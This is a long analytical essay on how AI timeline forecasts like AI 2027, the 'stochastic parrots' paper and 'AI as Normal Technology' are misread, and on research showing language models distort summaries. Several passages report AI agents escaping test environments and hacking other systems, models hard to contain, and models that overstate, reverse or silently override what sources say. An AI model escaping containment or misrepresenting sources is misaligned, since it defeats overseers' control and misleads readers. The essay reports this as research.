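The mode is 2027, because no other single year is as likely, but the median is 2030. Someone who held this view would be 80% confident that the event will happen after 2027, and could still truthfully call 2027 the most likely year.

In his launch post, Alexander called 2027 Kokotajlo's "modal prediction" and suggested that readers think of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a 20% chance of moving that fast or faster. The invented forecast fits both descriptions.

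The authors wrote the story by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, which may also have made its events happen faster. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from April 2025, warned that this method leads to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take.

Suppose a project has five stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. A story in which every stage has its likelier outcome finishes the project in five months, but the chance of that is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Nine months is both the median and the most likely total, because typically two stages run late. A story made of the likeliest next steps can therefore end sooner than the most likely finishing date. That is a good reason to use the authors' forecasts, rather than the dates in the story, to learn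 when they expect events to happen.

MIRI's commentary, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, also put the distinction in a heading, "Mode ≠ Median", and said that nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as in the story. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, apparently Jurkovic, quoted a version of that statement that made a possible exception for Jurkovic, and gave a median for AGI in the second half of 2028. The copy on MIRI's site doesn't include the exception.

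### What readers could see in April 2025

The website's introduction called the scenario "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like and "one of many possible futures". It also included the sentence "Our goal is predictive accuracy." *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog's copy of the introduction from 3 May 2025, includes all three phrases and doesn't mention medians in its main text.

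AI 2027 put the qualification in a footnote, which gave a median date for AGI "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and called the scenario "something like our mode". The copy with this wording lacks a paragraph added in November 2025, so it is probably older, but it doesn't prove the footnote's wording on launch day. Alexander's post and the MIRI commentary do show that people were drawing the distinction in the month of the launch.

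Readers of the PDF edition had less help because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave neither a median nor a mode in its introduction, though they did warn that "much of this is guesswork." They also called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, a much looser claim than a date in 2027.

Other passages on the website made the misreading more likely. One explanatory box is headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". Another describes AIs going from research engineering to surpassing all humans "over the course of 2027", and adds, "This represents roughly our median guess". The guess seems to be about the speed of this change, because *AI 2027* then says the change could be up to five times slower or faster. But a careful reader who knew what a median was could easily think the guess was about the year. The current version of *AI 2027*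 dates later additions but not these passages, so they are probably original.

Alexander's launch post has a similar problem. Its one-paragraph summary begins "we think" and has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In the next paragraph, he asks whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answers, "Sort of no". Anyone who copied only the summary would have lost that qualification, much as someone who read only Good's conclusions would have missed his condition about a docile machine.

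It was fair to call *AI 2027* a forecast. The FutureSearch forecaster Dan Schwarz, who had worked on the supplement, wrote in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that it "forecasts an R&D-based AI takeoff". The authors wanted readers to judge their accuracy, and calling it a story doesn't exempt them from that. The mistake was to report the year they considered most likely as one they confidently expected.

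### Later dates and headlines about a delay

The forecasts began to change almost immediately. On 7 May 2025, Lifland revised his two models in response to feedback, moving one median from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. According to a July note on the scenario's website, further changes had pushed the median back by a year and a half, though 2027 was still "a serious possibility".

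In January 2026 Lifland published a history of his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI. It includes quotations from the time for most of Kokotajlo's dates, so those dates don't depend on his memory.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | None listed | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | None listed |
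| November 2025 | "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

News organisations then reported that an expert had put off the date of a possible catastrophe, as in *The Guardian*'s headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Both men's dates had moved later, so the headline had the direction right, and it included the word "possible", which *Inc* left out.

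According to the AI Futures Project, the articles' comparisons were still wrong. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with a result from the project's new computer model, run with all its settings at their median values. They also attributed that result to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was using Lifland's settings by default.

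Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't. In the invented forecast above, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. A reporter who quoted the mode in April and the median in January would announce a three-year delay, even if the forecaster had changed nothing. The real changes were about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, if "2028" and "2031" mean the middle of those years.

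The authors accepted part of the blame. They called the mode-and-median comparison "tricky" because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's settings first, though the old version had labelled its settings as Lifland's.

### Was the median a retreat?

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

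A critic can see moving the median into the introduction as a retreat. The year was in the title from the start, but the authors made that change only after events had begun to fall behind the scenario. That same month, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Having two dates also gives forecasters two chances to look right, since they can point to the title if superhuman coders arrive in 2027 and to Lifland's median if the coders arrive in 2030.

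The project's history gives this criticism some support. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, which matches statements from the time. The first draft dates from January 2024, and a year later Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median for AGI. He moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. So the story followed the lead author's median for most of the writing, and 2027 became his "mode" only near the end. Alexander admitted that they had kept the year partly because it "would be annoying to change".

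But the authors made that change before publication, and Alexander disclosed it at launch. The November paragraph repeats what he wrote in April, so it isn't a retroactive reinterpretation. The authors did retreat from their estimates during 2025, publishing new figures as they did so.

The authors overstate one part of their defence. In January 2026 they wrote that they had done their best to make it clear that they were never confident in 2027. They had expressed uncertainty in several places, but mostly about the details of the story, and the most important sentence about the date was in a footnote. "Somewhat longer" was also an understatement for Lifland, whose overall median for a superhuman coder was about three years later than the story's.

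### The dates move earlier again

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with actual events. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take roughly eighteen months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

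The forecasts moved back toward earlier dates in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table above uses a different milestone, so the difference of two and a half years between its date and the new one doesn't measure a change in the forecast.

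FutureSearch (2026) described these changes in a retrospective on the forecast. It said that the others had drifted towards its own later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland had then "snapped back". It also used the superhuman coder as "a proxy for AGI", which merges two milestones that Lifland had dated a year apart.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become slightly earlier. They now thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

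Two months later, in October, Voss (2026) wrote in a news article, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had actually been 2028 when the scenario came out, and in January it was December 2030. The article reported a change of about two and a half years as one of seven, and its headline presented the delay as news after two updates in the other direction.

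On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They started from an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the 70–90% figure from August, which compared progress across a range of predictions.

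The November forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Now all the authors thought it would likely happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions.

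The update's full title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". As in 2025, the title is bolder than the text, which includes the word "likely" and a condition about slowing down. The update makes a stronger prediction than the earlier one, though "after all" makes it easy to read as a return to it. In April 2025 the authors called 2027 the most likely year, which can be true of a year with a 15% chance. The update's "likely" means a better than even chance that it happens in 2027, so that year is now both the mode and the median.

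## Sceptics misread too: "stochastic parrots" and "AI as normal technology"

Many people misread *AI 2027* because they knew little of it beyond the year in its title. Readers have made similar mistakes about two texts that people often cite against such forecasts. One is the 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". The other is the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence according to its authors.

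### What the parrots paper was about

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) asked whether language models could become too big. The linguist Emily Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led research on AI ethics at Google, and Angelina McMillan-Major. Most of the paper's arguments don't depend on whether a model understands anything.

They began with energy and money. By one estimate they cited, developing a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The 284 tonnes include an automated search for the best design, so training a finished design once would emit much less. They also asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

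"Stochastic Parrots" has a long section on training data. OpenAI gathered text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Engineers cleaned another dataset by deleting every page that contained one of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which would also remove pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document.

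"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also described harms that could follow once people read the output, such as reinforced stereotypes and fake posts that help extremists recruit. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

In lecture slides, Bender (2025) summarized the paper as five risks: environmental harm, financial costs, poorly documented data full of dominant views, text that reproduces oppression, and text that misleads people, which is the only one closely related to the parrot metaphor.

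### The passage that defines the phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a discussion of why people find language models' output convincing. When people talk, each has something to convey and keeps in mind what the other knows. They bring the same habits to a computer's text and so find meaning in it. But Bender and colleagues wrote that such text is produced without any intention to communicate, and that it isn't based on a "model of the world" or on any idea of what its reader is thinking. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

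"Stochastic" means governed by chance. Suppose a model gives "mat" a 60% chance of following "the cat sat on the", "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. It picks one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and does the same for the next word. After twenty choices it may well have produced a sentence nobody had written before, so a stochastic parrot doesn't have to copy whole passages.

Apart from its title and headings, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the phrase only twice in the main text. The first use is in a definition of what a language model is. The second is about one way of using language models, "used as stochastic parrots", in contrast to their use in speech recognition, where a model only helps to choose between possible transcriptions and the meaning comes from the person speaking.

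Some claims in "Stochastic Parrots" are much stronger than a warning about readers' habits. "Stochastic Parrots" says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding. It argues that the models have no access to meaning, because their training data contains only the form of language. But it doesn't say that models would do badly on the tests. It allows that a large model might "cheat its way through", so better scores alone wouldn't have changed the authors' minds.

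### How the phrase replaced the paper

The "stochastic parrots" paper was famous before it appeared, so its title was not the only reason people heard of it. In December 2020 Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper. According to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), search traffic for "large language models" went "from zero to 100" the next week, presumably on an index where 100 marks the peak.

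The phrase soon spread without the paper's other arguments. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", and that the American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. The Wikipedia article *Stochastic parrot*, in a copy from March 2026, begins by defining the phrase as a metaphor for systems that "statistically mimic text without real understanding". An article about a phrase should start with its meaning, but readers who stop there won't learn about the paper's arguments on costs and data.

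The Future of Life Institute, which had very different aims, also cited the paper in a 2023 open letter about the dangers of AI more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell's objection that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and ignored harms that AI was already causing. Someone who knew the paper only from that letter could easily mistake Mitchell and her co-authors for supporters of the campaign.

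### What the authors still accept

In an interview recorded in October 2024, Bender said that people deeply invested in AI had turned the phrase into "a sort of caricature of the argument". They took it as an insult to the machines, and then people began using it to insult each other. She thought the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

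She also recalled that the authors had felt "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, because in late 2020 few people used language models to generate text. She said this later, and the passage itself contains no hedge. Her doubt seems to have been about whether the risk mattered yet, rather than whether the description was right.

Bender still accepted the stronger claims. She said that a language model has no inner life and deals only in form, and that if its output is true or useful, "that's by chance". The next month she labelled chatbots with the phrase in a lecture title, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), so she has detached it from the rest of the paper, as opponents have.

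In the interview, Bender also responded to a scenario from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had imagined telling a language model to clone TikTok, capture all its users and steal its music. "No, you can't instruct it to do that for you," she said. Her answer is now out of date about the software, because AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her other point, that a social network's value comes from its people, still holds.

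Bender's co-authors may not agree with her. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post from 2026, Mitchell and others argued in 2025 that autonomous agents are unsafe, and their argument assumed that the models can do far more than parrot. The post also reports that Gebru has attacked the goal of building general AI but apparently doesn't share Bender's view that it is a con. This is a critic's reading of their work, but it is a good reason not to attribute Bender's later views to all four authors.

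### Seven claims under one phrase

The same post separates seven claims that people make when they call language models stochastic parrots. The last column compares each claim with the 2021 paper.

| Claim about language models | The post's verdict | In the 2021 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| They only track which words tend to follow which | Refuted | The definition sounds like this, but other passages separate newer models from word-counting ones |
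| They lack the internal steps of reasoning | Increasingly hard to defend | Partly, as a claim about understanding |
| Their skill is a brittle by-product of training | Weakening | Partly, where it says models exploit accidental cues in tests |
| They can't update their beliefs | Fails | No, though it warns that training data goes out of date |
| They can't be accountable for what they say | Survives, as a claim about social status | Yes |
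| They have no goals | Refuted, if it is an empirical claim | It denies only the intention to communicate |
| They lack consciousness or a soul | Impossible to refute | No |

The post borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for groups that share a word but mean different things by it. Someone who loses the argument about one claim can switch to another claim under the same slogan.

Critics accused of attacking a caricature can fairly reply that the paper does deny that the models understand language or have any model of the world. An earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, which the 2021 paper cites for its theory, went further. A commenter on the post noted that, according to that earlier paper, no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", the kind of sum language models now do easily.

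The post concedes that it may be unfair to demand philosophical precision from a paper written mainly to warn of practical dangers. Another objection is that Bender and colleagues were discussing systems trained to predict text. Developers now train chatbots further, for example by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind those people prefer. One commenter thought the description was correct for models before this extra training but not after.

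Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, is sympathetic to the "stochastic parrots" argument but went through its defining passage line by line and had doubts. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio pointed out that much of the web consists of people doing just that, but answered that the data preserves the form of their messages and not the intent. Salvaggio had most trouble with the claim that generated text involves no model of the reader, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio moved away from the parrot metaphor for systems made of several agents.

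### What "normal technology" meant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote at the start of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay of more than 15,000 words, that even electricity and the internet are "normal" in their sense. They were arguing against the idea that AI is too exceptional for lessons from earlier technologies to apply.

Their first main claim is about speed. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their stages with an example. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and a slower period of adaptation.

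Suppose invention takes one year, building a product takes two, and adoption takes seven. If AI made invention ten times faster, the whole process would take 9.1 years instead of ten. On this view, rapid progress in the laboratory can have gradual effects elsewhere, because laws, habits and organisations limit the speed of adoption.

The second claim, about safety, is that people can control AI without first aligning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that someone could accept their economic argument without accepting the safety claim.

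They wrote the guide because many readers had misunderstood the essay.

| What readers took the essay to mean | Narayanan and Kapoor's correction |
|---|---|
| AI is mundane | They expect profound effects |
| Its effects will be predictable | Social effects are hard to foresee, so institutions must be able to adapt |
| AI belongs to a class of "normal" technologies, as opposed to "abnormal" ones | People should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies |
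| Progress is stalling, as the disappointing release of GPT-5 showed | Effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly |
| Theirs is the sceptical extreme, and the truth lies between it and *AI 2027* | The two views rest on different accounts of cause and effect, and theirs may already be the middle ground |
| They should supply a scenario for 2027 or 2035 | The future depends on people's choices, so the essay is partly a prescription |
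| The dispute turns on whether AI can improve itself | Many obstacles lie outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them |
| Biology sets the limits of human ability | Human ability includes the use of tools, including AI |

The essay supports the first correction, since it compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they could have been more explicit about what "normal" doesn't mean and about AI that improves itself, so a reader who missed those points in April wasn't necessarily careless.

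The guide also makes the thesis sound more modest, calling it "a very weak claim", almost a tautology to people who share the outlook behind it. That is reasonable for the thesis's idea that technology affects society through a long chain of causes, but not for its claim that control isn't especially hard, which could easily turn out to be false.

### How much the titles explain

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against. They said they left out the "a" before "normal" because they meant AI as a whole, not one particular technology, which few readers could have worked out from the missing word.

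Critics of "AI as Normal Technology" targeted the word "normal". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called his reply "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". In 2026, a LessWrong writer published *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the best case that the title is at fault. Its author, who worried about misunderstanding the view, took Narayanan to expect gradual progress over the next few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of their work. If so, the post concludes, "normal" is "just the wrong word for this". Readers who expect something tame from the title are taking "normal" in its ordinary sense.

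The title explains more of the drift for "AI as Normal Technology" than for the parrots paper. Narayanan and Kapoor immediately reject the mundane reading of "normal" that their title invites. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does deny that the models refer to meaning, as its title suggests, but it also includes pages about energy and data that the phrase "stochastic parrot" doesn't hint at.

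### The texts and the slogans in 2026

In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. That result is hard to describe as haphazard stitching. The LessWrong post also cites research suggesting that some models develop partly coherent internal representations of the subjects they reason about, which counts against the claim that they have no model of the world.

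None of this affects the paper's arguments about energy, undocumented data or accountability. Its warning that readers would mistake generated text for the words of an accountable person matters more now that so many people read such text. A defender can still argue that the machine has no intention to communicate, but we can no longer infer much from that about what it can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" forecast that AI would be adopted slowly. The title sounds like a forecast of slow progress in AI, which would have been badly wrong. The adoption forecast has done better. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it daily in the third quarter. In a McKinsey survey published in August, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating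 profit was unchanged at 37%.

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. It argues that good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which no one could remove with the information available. For example, if an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 under the squared scoring rule. A team that says 60% averages 0.22, so a machine could reduce the team's average error by at most 0.01.

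Alexander had objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting skill, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether he thought they were suggesting that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. That was a caricature too, since, as they then acknowledged, Alexander had emphasised that human performance isn't fixed.

The results so far are close. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but later results may soon contradict it if the bots keep improving.

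Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This refutes the broader claim that machines can't beat people at persuasion. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim, because people who are glad to donate may not be acting against their self-interest.

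Their remarks on self-improvement look less secure. In September 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and accepted that such AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research makes "nowhere close" hard to defend, though it doesn't show that AI can now repeatedly improve itself.

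The safety argument has held up worst. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. By December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If any test with a route to the outside world counts as deployment, then so does much of development. Axios reported in November that both companies also had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests.

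## What language models do to a summary

Anyone who wants to know what "AI as Normal Technology" argues can ask a chatbot instead of reading the essay. Many people already get news this way. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. If a chatbot's summary leaves out a condition, most of its readers probably won't find out.

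### Summaries of scientific papers

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The originals were 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles.

They called a conclusion "generalised" if it had any of these features:

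- It described a whole category without saying how many members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It stated a result in the present tense, as if it applied beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action, such as prescribing a treatment.

All other conclusions were "restricted". A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained a generalised conclusion and the original didn't. Two experts coded every text, and a third researcher, who didn't know where the summaries came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement between the coders was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. They didn't judge whether the scientists' own conclusions were justified.

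In one of the trials, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 turned this into the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added "safe", which wasn't in the original conclusion.

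Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
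| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 | 51 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

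They also compared the models with experts who write short summaries of medical research for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the original articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles, and their summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations. The experts were writing for other doctors, so university press officers might have done worse.

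A journalist who correctly copies "five times more likely" could still mislead readers, because the figure is an odds ratio. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a generalisation, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or a probability of about 55%, which is less than three times 20%. The problem is worse for Llama 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee describe its summaries as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to generalise, although the counts are 89 for the summaries and 20 for the abstracts.

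The measure also depends heavily on grammar. For the four oldest models, Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by type, and under every prompt the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. Some of these changes are fairly harmless because many readers would take both versions the same way. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and a summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them.

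*Generics in science communication* (2026), a later study, may help explain the habit. It reports that language models rated general claims about science more highly than either the public or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such claims for reporting results, while people clearly disliked them.

### Newer models and lost hedges

Essays about AI alignment are mostly in the present tense already, so a test based on tense would miss most of the drift in their summaries. Changes to words such as "may" and "probably" matter more. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a claim when they reword it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

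In the science task, models had to rewrite 397 sentences, each reporting a scientific finding, as if for *The New York Times*. In the radiology task, they only had to paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the most capable of these models made a claim more or less certain.

| Model | Science: more certain | Science: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
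|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

Smaller models also changed the certainty of 38–64% of scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them, a task that invites less bold language than writing a newspaper story. Journalists changed it in 24% of cases in their own stories about the same findings. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had other information and other aims.

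Most of these models still tend to overstate, as older research found, though GPT-5.4 more often weakened scientific claims. The practical advice from 2025 has held up less well. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but a small Claude model changed the certainty of 75% of the findings it rewrote as news. They also recommended setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word instead of picking partly at random. This greatly reduced overgeneralisation in their study, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased distortion. The two teams measured different things, so both results could be right.

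Instructions helped more in the newer study. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, so averaging them made the rewrites look much more accurate than the individual sentences were.

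Language models can report statistics accurately and still add unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Across 51 checked summaries, the average was 2.73 for statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that weren't in the trial record. Similarly, a model might report the 10% figure from AI Impacts' survey correctly and then add an unsupported sentence about what researchers believe.

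### Changing what an author thinks

A model can also alter an opinion while correcting someone's grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. One student argued that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked only to fix the grammar, a Claude model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

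In a separate experiment, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and some of them could use a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. This appears in the paper's introduction as a "70% change" in stance, which sounds as if seven essays in ten became neutral. If 30% of essays had been neutral without a chatbot, a 70% increase would bring the share to only 51%. The heavy users also chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have already cared less about the question.

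A summary may be especially likely to drift when the source conflicts with the model's training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests this with documents built around a central claim that may be false or controversial. Annotators check whether the summary keeps the claim at full strength or changes, weakens, corrects or avoids it. The paper's full title attributes models' tendency to "silently override" their sources to alignment training, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless. Correcting a false claim misleads readers who want to know what the author wrote, though it might help those who want to learn about the subject itself. A summary of Yudkowsky's views that quietly made them more moderate would misrepresent him even if the moderate view were right.

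### When models retell one another

Chatbots increasingly draw on web pages that other models helped to write. To study what happens over many steps, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a human-written text, then gave its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks (rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, or continuing it), for a total of 1,800 chains.

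The text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length were measured at each step. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Difficulty changed little after one step but a lot over many, so testing a single summary would not have revealed the larger change. Some models lengthened texts and others shortened them. Rephrasing changed texts least, presumably because it gives the model the least freedom.

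Perez and colleagues also looked for "attractors", values towards which texts drift wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line relating its value at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

final value = *a* + *b* × initial value

If *b* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to *a* / (1 − *b*). For example, if *a* is 300 characters and *b* is 0.4 for length, a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after two, while a text of 200 characters grows to 380 and then 452. Both approach 500 characters. Texts approach the limit faster when *b* is closer to zero.

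None of these measures compares the text's claims with those in the original. "The machine will obey" and "The machine will not obey" are almost equally long, difficult and polite, so a chain could reverse an argument with little effect on the results.

Perez and colleagues borrowed the design from the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described it in his 1932 book "Remembering". Bartlett had one person read a passage, such as a Native American folk tale or a description of a sporting event, and write it down from memory, then gave that version to the next person. The retellings lost details, and people tended to replace unfamiliar things with familiar ones, changing canoes to boats, for example. His participants had to rely on memory, whereas a model has the whole text in front of it, so forgetting can't explain the model's changes in the same way.

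Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, checked whether facts survived when small models translated texts from English into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage. Few real texts are translated back and forth like this, and the models are now old.

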